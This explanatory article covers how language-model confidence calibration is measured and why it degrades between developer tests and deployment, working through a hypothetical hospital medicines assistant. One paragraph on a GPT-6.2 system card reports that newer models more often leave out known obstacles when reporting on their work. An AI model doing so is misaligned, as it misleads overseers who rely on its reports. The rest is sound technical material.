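# Whether calibration measured by AI developers holds in the domains where models are deployed

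## Calibration, confidence scores and the chain from developer to deployer

A language model is calibrated when its confidence in its answers matches the share of them that are correct. If a calibrated model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence each, about 80 of them are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines this formally as the condition that, for every p between 0 and 1, answers given with confidence p have probability p of being correct. Statisticians applied the same idea to forecasters decades before anyone applied it to neural networks.

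Calibrated confidence helps people decide which answers to check. An organisation can set a threshold, accept the answers that score above it and pass the rest to a person. This works only if answers scored 0.80 are correct as often in daily use as they were in testing, and the organisation that tests the model is usually not the one that uses it. The developer trains and releases the model, and tests it on questions of its own choosing. An integrator may then fine-tune the model (train it further on extra examples) or build a product on it for others. The deployer uses the result on real cases.

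In a hypothetical case, a hospital (the deployer) buys a medicines assistant from a software vendor (the integrator), which built it on a general-purpose model from a large AI company (the developer). Nurses and junior doctors type in questions about doses and interactions, and the assistant gives each answer a confidence score. By default, it displays answers that score 0.80 or more and sends all other questions to the on-call pharmacist. The developer has published a calibration chart for the underlying model, and the hospital has to decide whether that chart justifies relying on the 0.80 threshold on its wards.

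### Calibration and accuracy

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Calibration is how closely that share matches the model's confidence, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose models A, B and C each answer the same 100 questions and get 70 right.

If a model attaches 70% confidence to every answer and gets 70% of them right, it is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its scores to tell a good answer from a bad one. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives this example, and *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) proves more generally that a score fixed at the model's overall accuracy has a calibration error of exactly zero.

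Model B gives 90% confidence to fifty answers, of which 45 are right, and 50% to the other fifty, of which 25 are right. It is also perfectly calibrated, but a hospital using it could send the fifty low-confidence answers to a pharmacist and display the other fifty, which contain five errors. With model A, fifty answers picked at random would contain about fifteen errors. Model C gives 95% confidence to every answer. Like the other two, it is right 70% of the time, so it is overconfident by 25 points.

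A deployer therefore needs confidence scores that are right on average and higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Model A's scores meet only the first requirement.

### Where the confidence number comes from

Measuring calibration requires a confidence score for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is right. The score is harder to define, because there are several ways to get one from a language model.

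**Token confidence** combines the probabilities a language model assigned to the tokens in its answer. A token is a word or a piece of one. The model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. If a three-token answer has probabilities 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, multiplying them gives 0.68, the probability of the whole answer. That product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean, which is 0.88 here. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) uses the ordinary average, also 0.88. The choice of method can decide whether a question on the ward goes to the pharmacist, which happens at 0.68 but not at 0.88.

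Computing any of these scores requires token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't provide. The score also depends on wording. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer, but the model divides its probability between the two phrasings. The text before an answer can have a large effect too. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) raised the mean token confidence of identical answers from 0.149 to 0.732 by changing the preceding text.

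**Verbalized confidence** is a number or a phrase, such as "almost certain", that the model writes when prompted to state how likely its answer is to be correct. It requires only the text output and adds almost no cost, so it is the obvious choice for a vendor working through another company's interface. Models tend to produce high, round numbers. The figure is generated text like the rest of the reply, so it can be well calibrated over a thousand answers without reflecting how the model arrived at any particular one.

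**Agreement among repeated samples** can serve as a confidence score. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens, and the score is the share of samples that match the answer under test. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* draws ten samples, so seven matches give 0.70. This method also needs only text output, but ten samples cost roughly ten times as much as one. Someone must also decide what counts as a match, since "10 mg twice daily" and "20 mg once daily" give the same daily total but are different instructions to a nurse. The method assumes, as Matta and colleagues state openly, that variation between samples reflects the model's uncertainty, so a model that gives the same wrong dose in all ten samples scores 1.00.

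**Asking whether a proposed answer is true.** Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, introduced this method as P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The model first answers a question, then receives a second prompt containing the question and its answer, with an instruction to say whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If "True" has a probability of 0.63 and "False" 0.07, the score is 0.63 ÷ 0.70, or 0.90. This method again requires token probabilities, plus one short extra call to the model. Kadavath and colleagues found the scores well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples and less well calibrated without them. They also noticed that models tend to rate their own answers as plausible, which raises the score.

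Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can instead train a small classifier on them to predict whether an answer is correct, but a hospital buying a finished product will rarely have that access.

### Three measures on ten answers

The hospital's pharmacists grade ten answers from the assistant. The last column shows the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

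| Answer | Confidence | Verdict | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | correct | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 0.95 | correct | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.92 | wrong | 0.8464 |
| 4 | 0.90 | correct | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.85 | correct | 0.0225 |
| 6 | 0.75 | wrong | 0.5625 |
| 7 | 0.70 | correct | 0.0900 |
| 8 | 0.65 | wrong | 0.4225 |
| 9 | 0.55 | wrong | 0.3025 |
| 10 | 0.45 | correct | 0.3025 |

Six of the ten answers are correct and the mean confidence is 0.77, so the assistant is overconfident by 17 percentage points. At the threshold of 0.80, it displays answers 1 to 5. Their mean confidence of 0.92 implies an error rate of 8%, but the actual rate is 20% (one of the five is wrong).

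**Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

With bins 0.2 wide, answers 1 to 5 share a bin with mean confidence 0.92 and accuracy 0.80. Answers 6 to 8 have mean confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.33, and answers 9 and 10 have mean confidence and accuracy of 0.50. ECE, which is 0 for perfect calibration, is therefore 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.37 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.17.

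The choice of bins affects the result. With bins 0.1 wide, the same ten answers give an ECE of 0.33. Much of that increase comes from having so few answers, since a bin with one answer can only have an accuracy of 0 or 1. Kim and Kang used 734 to 1,155 questions at a time, and changing the ECE estimator changed the difference between two confidence signals by at most 0.027. Conventions also vary. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each bin, and Matta and colleagues square the gaps before averaging and then take the root. That last formula gives 0.22 on the three wide bins. Two published figures are comparable only if they use the same binning and formula.

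**The Brier score** is the mean of the last column:

Brier score = sum of (confidence − outcome)² ÷ number of answers

The Brier score here is 2.56 ÷ 10, or 0.256, and lower is better. A constant confidence of 0.50 would give 0.25 on any set of answers, and a constant 0.60, the assistant's actual accuracy, would give 0.24 on this one, so the assistant's varied confidence scores do slightly worse than either constant. The Brier score improves when confidence separates good answers from bad and worsens when confidence is too high or too low. In this table, the overconfidence raises the score by more than the separation lowers it. ECE does not measure separation, so models A and B would both have an ECE of zero, but A would have a Brier score of 0.21 and B a score of 0.17.

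**Ranking quality (AUROC)** is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

AUROC = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer

Tied pairs count as half. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Answers 1 and 2 each outscore all four wrong answers, answers 4 and 5 each outscore three, answer 7 outscores two and answer 10 outscores none. The correct answer therefore scores higher in 16 of the 24 pairs, which gives 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

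AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Subtracting 0.30 from every score in the table leaves it at 0.67, although the assistant would then send all ten questions to the pharmacist. A vendor's high AUROC therefore doesn't show whether answers scored 0.80 are correct 80% of the time. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 159 papers and found that 146 test confidence against correctness, but 81 of those report only ranking measures such as AUROC.

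**A reliability diagram** plots each bin's confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The hospital's ten answers would give three points: one at 0.92 confidence and 0.80 accuracy, one at 0.70 and 0.33, and one on the diagonal at 0.50. The middle point looks alarming, but it represents only three answers. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many answers each point represents, so readers also need a histogram of the confidence scores. For a threshold, the points with confidence above it matter most, because nobody checks those answers.

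The choice of confidence signal can change all of these measures. Matta and colleagues put 1,500 short factual questions to one open model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, and compared several signals of its confidence. Agreement among sixteen samples had a root-mean-square calibration error of 0.251 and an AUROC of 0.825. The figures were 0.778 and 0.559 for verbalized confidence, and 0.700 and 0.596 for P(True), because both signals clustered near certainty whether or not the answer was right. The study covers one model on one hard set of questions, and earlier studies disagree about which signal is best, but it shows that a claim about a model's calibration is incomplete unless it specifies the signal.

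### What changes on the way to the ward

The developer's chart describes a particular test. By the time a nurse uses the assistant, most parts of that test have changed.

| | Developer's test | Hospital's use |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects | Typed questions about one patient's medicines |
| Weights | The model as released | The model after the vendor's fine-tuning on clinical text |
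| Prompt | A short test instruction | The vendor's system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before every question |
| Retrieved documents | None | Pages from the hospital's own list of approved medicines |
| Confidence signal | Probability of the chosen option letter | A percentage written after the answer |
| Correctness rule | Match with the answer key | A pharmacist accepts the drug, dose, route and interval |

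Kim and Kang call a full set of such measurement choices a "protocol". It covers everything that stays fixed during a calibration measurement: the questions, the prompt, the confidence signal, the correctness rule and the metric.

The correctness rule is the easiest of these to overlook because changing it doesn't change the model. Suppose answer 4 in the table above named the right drug and dose but the wrong interval. It would be correct under an answer key that lists only drug and dose, but the hospital's pharmacist would mark it wrong. Marking it wrong raises the ECE from 0.17 to 0.27 and the Brier score from 0.256 to 0.336, and makes two of the five displayed answers errors. Rules used in research can be looser still. Under Kim and Kang's default rule, an answer is correct if it contains the reference answer, so "metformin 5 g twice daily", an overdose, would be correct if the reference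 answer were "metformin".

Small changes to the form of a question can also affect calibration. Kadavath and colleagues tested models that were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. When the researchers replaced one of the options with "none of the above", the same models became markedly less accurate and less well calibrated, though the subject matter had not changed.

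A product may also need several steps to reach an answer, as when the assistant finds the right page in the medicines list and then reads the dose from it. Lin and colleagues show that good calibration at each step does not guarantee it for the final answer. Suppose each of two steps succeeds half the time and has a confidence score of 0.50, so both are perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the scores gives 0.25, but the final answer is right half the time if both steps succeed on the same questions, and never right if each succeeds only where the other fails.

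Even with the protocol unchanged, a model that is well calibrated on average can be poorly calibrated on some kinds of question. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 questions, the model answers each with 0.90 confidence, and 900 answers are correct. The ECE is zero. But if 100 of those questions are about children's doses and the model gets only 60 of them right, a children's hospital that asks only such questions will see overconfidence of 30 percentage points, even though the developer's figure was accurate. Matta and colleagues argue more generally that calibration is a property of a confidence score paired with a distribution of questions. Their formal proof uses an extreme case, the subset of questions that the model answers wrongly, which nobody could pick out in advance. Selecting questions by topic, as hospitals routinely do, or by difficulty can have the same effect.

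Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that if a model gives every answer the same confidence q and has accuracy a, its ECE is |a − q|. They use this to criticise comparisons between models, since of two overconfident models that state the same confidence, the more accurate one gets the better score. Across 40 comparisons of model pairs, a larger lead in accuracy tended to go with a lower ECE relative to the other model, with a correlation of −0.67. The formula also shows how one model's ECE can rise when it faces harder questions. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.90 has an ECE of 0.02 on exam questions if it is right 88% of the time, and of 0.20 on a hospital ward if it is right 70% of the time.

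A calibration figure describes a model together with a measurement protocol and a set of questions. A change in any of these may make the figure inaccurate, but not always. If the ward's questions are harder and the assistant's confidence and accuracy both drop to 0.70, the scores are still calibrated, and more questions fall below the threshold and go to the pharmacist. The developer's chart contains no data on whether confidence does drop in step with accuracy, so this has to be measured.

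## What developers and outside testers publish about calibration

The hospital in the example starts with a calibration chart for the underlying model, but few real deployers have one. OpenAI published such a chart for GPT-4 in 2023, but developers now mostly publish accuracy scores and error rates. Calibration figures for recent commercial models come largely from outside testers.

### The GPT-4 plots

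OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains two reliability diagrams, both based on the same subset of MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Confidence is the probability the model assigned to each of the option letters A to D. The first plot shows the model after pre-training, when it had only learned to predict text, and OpenAI calls it "highly calibrated". The second shows the model after post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI writes that this step "hurts calibration significantly", and the expected calibration error (ECE) printed on the plots rises from 0.007 to 0.074. Only the second plot applied to OpenAI's customers, because they used the post-trained model. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports a similar decline in calibration in a small open model after Direct Preference Optimization,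 a form of post-training that uses pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other.

Even the second plot doesn't quite show what a deployer needs, because it covers all four letters of each question, including the three the model didn't choose. Suppose a model gives 0.94 to its chosen letter and 0.02 to each of the others, and the chosen letter is right 70% of the time. The model is overconfident in its answers by 24 percentage points. Each of the other three letters is right 10% of the time, so the model underestimates each by 8 points. Averaged over all four letters, the ECE is 0.12, half the ECE for the answers a user would see.

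*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) measured calibration on practice material for the US medical licensing exam, using only the probability the model gave to the option it selected. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while the older GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. These results are more useful to a hospital than the MMLU plots because the questions are medical and the probability is for the answer given. However, the method needs lettered options for the model to score, which a nurse's typed question doesn't have.

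### What system cards contain now

Developers usually publish a technical report or "system card" with a major model, describing how they tested it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked for calibration results in these documents for nine model families: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. They found results on dozens of benchmarks for every family but no calibration results for any of them. They call the GPT-4 report a notable exception that later releases did not follow. They present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. The review doesn't cover GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, so a deployer considering one of those has to check its card directly.

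The factual reliability sections of OpenAI's recent system cards deal with hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. In OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect and 4.8% of its responses had at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 12.7% and 22.0% for the older o3 model. These rates come from real ChatGPT traffic, which is closer to deployment than an exam is. But they are averages over all responses, so a hospital can't use them to tell which responses contain major errors.

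The GPT-6 Astra card, which OpenAI published in September 2026, uses a harder set of conversations, in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI measures how often the new model makes any error in them and how often it repeats the flagged one. Astra does better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures. OpenAI warns that the absolute rates should be much higher than in ordinary use, so they can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often a deployer will see an error. Two OpenAI releases from October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), list the same single test under "Hallucinations" in their contents.

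The Astra card also has a health section, which reports a length-adjusted score of 64.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, a test of open-ended answers for clinicians. The answers are marked against a list of criteria, so the score is not the percentage that are safe to act on. None of the answers has a confidence score.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews the card's headline findings, which concern cybersecurity, self-improvement, alignment, jailbreaks, awareness of being tested, monitoring and protection against copying. The one closest to calibration is that the new models more often leave out known obstacles when they report on their work. A hospital would want to know that, but it doesn't show how likely a model's answers are to be right, which is what a calibration measurement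 concerns.

A card can also mention calibration without giving a calibration figure. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the card treats calibration as one part of honesty, meaning that the model should express appropriate uncertainty and not guess when its confidence is low. The summary also describes hallucination tests. A deployer should therefore look for a reliability diagram or a numerical calibration error, and for the confidence signal used to produce it.

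### ConfidenceBench

The most direct outside measurement of commercial models comes from ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions, which they keep private so that developers can't train on them. There are 50 questions of each of four kinds:

- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
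- arithmetic in which one rounding slip leads to a plausible wrong option
- recall of a particular word from a well-known book
- "unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

Each model was prompted to give a letter and the probability that it is right, as a whole number from 0 to 100, and was told that 25 means a random guess. The confidence signal is therefore verbalized. Each model answered the whole set three times. A volunteer with internet access also answered it once, with one minute per question.

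| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 0.705 | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.766 | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.721 | 0.131 | 0.091 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.367 | 0.344 |

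Results varied widely between models, and newer models didn't always do better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both of the Gemini 2.5 models in the test. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they had little relation to whether it was right. Settings also made some difference. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort and 0.117 at the standard setting.

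ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the Brier scores with 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and always states 25%. Five models did worse than that. The comparison is harsher than it looks, because a random guesser who admits to guessing gets a fairly good Brier score. Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five, at 0.191. But a model with its accuracy of 0.673 that stated 67.3% every time would score 0.220, so Opus 4.1's varied confidence did carry some information. Flash-Lite fails this easier test too: a constant 55.3% would have given it 0.247, and it scored 0.367.

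Small differences near the top of the table mean little. A perfectly calibrated model with 200 answers spread evenly over the ten bins used here would have an ECE of about 0.07 by chance. That figure would be lower if the answers fell into only a few bins, but 0.067 and 0.069 are still too close to it to rank two models. Repeating the test three times doesn't remove the problem, because all three runs use the same questions.

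ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, a difference that would matter greatly to a hospital. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. On the unknowable ones, the stronger models tended to state 25% confidence and were right far more often than that. With a threshold of 0.80, an underconfident assistant sends the pharmacist questions it could have answered, while an overconfident one displays more wrong doses than its scores imply.

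When a model refuses, ffrench-Constant and colleagues substitute a random letter at 25% confidence, which is right a quarter of the time and so is calibrated by construction. GPT-5 Nano, for example, refused or gave an unusable answer 18.7% of the time, so nearly a fifth of its result reflects this scoring rule. Most refusals were on questions about words in books, where models declined to reproduce copyrighted text.

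GPT-5 Mini's ECE of 0.091 on ConfidenceBench did not carry over to two other tasks. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports that the model's verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.329 on a dataset about humour in edited headlines and 0.624 on one about the sense of control that a text expresses. The tasks, prompts and correctness rules all differ from those in ConfidenceBench, so the comparison can't show which of them caused the increase.

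### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) tests models on very difficult questions from many academic disciplines. Each model stated a confidence from 0% to 100% with its answer, and the paper reports each model's root-mean-square calibration error alongside its accuracy. In early 2025 the best model got 8% of the full set right, and every model tested had a calibration error above 70 percentage points.

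Much of that error follows from how they chose the questions. They rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer, so those models were bound to score badly, and any that kept its usual high confidence would have a large error. A model that always states 90% confidence is off by 82 points if it gets 8% right, while a successor that states the same confidence but gets 70% right is off by only 20. The published error does show that those models failed to recognise questions beyond their ability. But a pharmacist's typical question is far easier, and the exam can't show whether an assistant's confidence is accurate on it.

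### AA-Omniscience and the rate of guessing

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, in which a model may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions declined)

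In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The formula for this rate contains no confidence score, so the rate can't measure whether confidence matches accuracy. The figures are still attractive to a deployer who can't find calibration figures for the same models, because they cover current models.

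Suppose models D and E each face 100 questions. D attaches 75% confidence to every answer it gives, and E attaches 95%.

| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 10 |
| Wrong | 20 | 9 |
| Declined | 20 | 81 |
| Hallucination rate | 20 ÷ 40 = 50% | 9 ÷ 90 = 10% |
| Share of given answers that are right | 60 ÷ 80 = 75% | 10 ÷ 19 = 53% |
| Stated confidence | 75% | 95% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.42 |

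E has a much lower hallucination rate than D, but nearly half of the answers it gives are wrong and it is badly overconfident. D guesses often and is perfectly calibrated. If D instead stated 99% confidence in every answer, its ECE would rise to 0.24 and its hallucination rate would stay at 50%.

The rate is still useful in combination with accuracy. If a is the share of all questions answered correctly and h is the hallucination rate, then:

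share of given answers that are wrong = h(1 − a) ÷ (a + h(1 − a))

For D this is 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 25%, and for E it is 0.09 ÷ 0.19, or 47%. A deployer can use the formula to compare models on what users would see. But it describes the model's own decisions to decline the firm's questions, and a hospital that sets a threshold of 0.80 is making a different decision with a different score.

### What a deployer can infer from each figure

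| Published figure | What it supports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 calibration plots | Post-training made the probabilities of option letters less accurate on exam questions | Typed questions, stated percentages and every later model |
| Error rate on ChatGPT traffic | How often answers contain errors, averaged over ordinary use | Which answers contain them, and the rate in any one specialty |
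| Error rate on flagged conversations | Whether a new model does better than an old one on difficult cases | The error rate in ordinary use, and any confidence score |
| ConfidenceBench | Whether stated percentages were roughly right on short multiple-choice puzzles | Specialist subjects, long answers and models released since |
| Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam | Whether a model lowers its confidence on questions beyond its ability | Confidence on questions that it can usually answer |
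| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | How often a model guesses when it doesn't get the answer right | Whether its confidence scores are accurate |

A hospital could reasonably use these figures to shortlist models. A poor result, like Flash-Lite's on ConfidenceBench, is a good reason to distrust a threshold based on that model's stated percentages until someone has tested it locally. A good result is much weaker evidence that a threshold will work, because the questions, the prompt and often the confidence signal will be different on the ward.

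The hospital needs to know what percentage of answers scored at or above its 0.80 threshold are correct. The closest outside measurements are two charts by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, which show the percentage of answers that were correct at each level of stated confidence for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The questions were about marbles, arithmetic, novels and kiosks.

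## What happens to confidence when the questions change

Suppose the developer did publish the figure the hospital wants, and it looked good: of the answers that scored 0.9 in testing, 90% were correct. The hospital uses the same model, prompt and confidence signal, but its questions differ from those in the test. Researchers call this difference domain shift. It can change the percentage of answers scoring 0.9 that are correct on the ward, even though the model hasn't changed.

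### The mix of questions behind a score

The 90% is an average over every kind of question that received a score of 0.9. Suppose there were two kinds. At that score, the model was right on 98% of routine questions, such as the usual adult dose of a painkiller. It was right on only 70% of specialist ones, such as the dose for a newborn with kidney failure. In the developer's test, five routine questions scored 0.9 for every two specialist ones:

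(5 × 0.98 + 2 × 0.70) ÷ 7 = 0.90

The score looks perfectly calibrated. Now a specialist unit starts using the model, and 80% of the questions that score 0.9 there are specialist ones:

0.20 × 0.98 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.756

Out of every 100 answers with a score of 0.9, about 24 are now wrong instead of 10, and all of them clear the hospital's threshold of 0.80. The general formula is:

accuracy at a score = sum over kinds of question of (that kind's share of the answers with the score) × (accuracy on that kind at the score)

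A change in the mix of questions alters the share of each type but not the model's accuracy on each type. It can also work in the deployer's favour. A clinic with only routine questions would find 98% of these answers correct.

The formula uses shares of the answers that score 0.9, which can differ from the shares of all questions. Suppose 80% of a unit's questions are specialist, but the model gives a score of 0.9 to only half of them and to all the routine ones. Out of 100 questions, 40 specialist and 20 routine ones then score 0.9, and the accuracy at that score is 79.3%. Lowering confidence on some specialist questions therefore partly protects the deployer.

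A hospital that knew the model's accuracy on both kinds of question could correct the developer's figure without grading any new answers. It would count how many of its own answers at 0.9 confidence were of each kind and weight the two accuracies by those shares. This method, called reweighting, requires the developer to have sorted its test questions into kinds that matter to the hospital. A single published average doesn't show the accuracy for each kind. Reweighting also can't help with a kind of question that was missing from the test, because the model's accuracy on it was never measured.

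### When the correct answer changes

Reweighting works only if answers to routine questions with a score of 0.9 are still right 98% of the time. This no longer holds if the correct answers to those questions change. Suppose the hospital lowers its maximum dose for a drug after a safety warning. Nurses ask the same questions in the same proportions, and the model gives the same answers with the same scores, but some of those answers are now wrong. The developer graded its test under the old rule, so someone has to grade the answers again to find the new errors, which reweighting the old results can't reveal.

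The correct answer to a legal question often changes. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) point out that a statute in force in 2021 may later stop applying because of a court ruling or a new law. They wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about pairs of European Union legal acts in which, for example, one act repeals, corrects or extends the other. They consider medical knowledge mostly stable by contrast, which is fair for anatomy but less so for dosing guidance, which hospitals revise. The paper includes no calibration figures, but it implies that a figure for legal questions needs a date and a jurisdiction.

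### Harder questions and the hard-easy effect

Questions of the same kind may also be harder in use than they were in the test. A model stays calibrated if its confidence falls as much as its accuracy, but confidence often falls less. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) examined this problem in classifiers, which sort inputs into fixed categories. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as test images were blurred or otherwise distorted more heavily. Good calibration on the original images did not guarantee good calibration on the distorted ones.

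Psychologists have known about a similar pattern in people, called the hard-easy effect, since the 1970s. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. Difficulty affects accuracy directly but confidence only weakly, so confidence stays closer to its usual level when accuracy rises or falls.

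Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, looked for this effect in eleven language models from 2024 and 2025. They designed a set of questions, LifeEval, in which difficulty can vary while everything else stays the same. Each prompt gives an American's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

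The researchers calculate the actual probability from US Social Security life tables by adding up the chances of death at each age within the margin. They also calculate the highest probability any guess could achieve and define difficulty as one minus that figure, so the difficulty is fixed before any model answers. If they had called a question hard whenever the models got it wrong, overconfidence on hard questions would have followed almost automatically.

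With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but their actual probability of being right was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. From the easiest questions to the hardest, the probability of being right fell by 82 points, while confidence fell by only 46.

The effect varied greatly between models. Michael and colleagues measured it as the slope of overconfidence against difficulty, where 0 means confidence falls as much as it should when questions get harder and a value near 1 means it hardly changes. The slope was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3, which stated about 80% confidence on average when its accuracy was 53%. The slope averaged 0.732 for the six chat models and 0.168 for the five reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering.

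Some of that advantage may come from memory. About 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed strong evidence of recalling the life tables, and these models had the two lowest slopes. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed such evidence in only 0.1% of its responses and still had a slope of 0.180. The hard-easy effect also remained when the researchers kept only the responses with no sign of recall.

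The margin in a LifeEval prompt indicates how hard the question is, which makes difficulty easier for the models to judge than it would be with a nurse's question in a hospital. The researchers also used ordinary test questions, where models have to judge the difficulty for themselves. The table below gives mean confidence minus accuracy for four of the models, in percentage points, with accuracy in brackets. A positive number means overconfidence.

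| Model | Science questions | Reading passages | True-or-false trivia | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −5 (97%) | −14 (93%) | +8 (85%) | +50 (36%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −5 (97%) | −16 (99%) | +8 (84%) | +26 (45%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2 (98%) | −6 (99%) | +14 (85%) | +1 (97%) |
| GPT-o3 | −15 (98%) | −22 (98%) | −3 (86%) | −15 (97%) |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 follow the hard-easy pattern closely. A deployer who had measured either model on science questions would have expected slight underconfidence on logic puzzles, but found severe overconfidence. The puzzles were easy for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-o3, and neither was much overconfident on them. The pattern therefore depends on how hard the questions are for the particular model, which may have little to do with how hard people find them. There were only 86 logic puzzles, but sampling error can't account for a gap of 50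 points.

The hard-easy effect predicts that a model will be overconfident in specialist domains where it is much less accurate than in the developer's test. Suppose a model's confidence and accuracy are both 90% on general questions, but its accuracy falls to 70% on specialist ones. If the model followed the average rate in LifeEval, where confidence fell about 5.6 points for every 10 points of accuracy, its confidence would be about 79%, which is 9 points too high. The rate differs between models, and their individual rates give overconfidence of between almost zero and nearly 20 points. The effect also predicts that a model will be underconfident in specialist domains where it is almost always right.

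Questions can get harder without a change of subject. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models sixty graduate-level economics problems, with and without an added passage that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. The models also tended to rate the problems as easier when the passage was there, which is worse than if their ratings hadn't changed. Despite the paper's title, these ratings measured difficulty, not confidence, so they don't give a calibration error. Questions from a ward often include details of the patient's history that don't affect the dose, and may include more of them than exam questions do.

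### Medical specialties and examinations

Research on medical questions shows how far calibration can vary within a single profession. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 questions from each of 20 specialties, drawn from MedMCQA, a large collection of Indian medical entrance exam questions. After each answer, the researchers showed the model its answer and asked it to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

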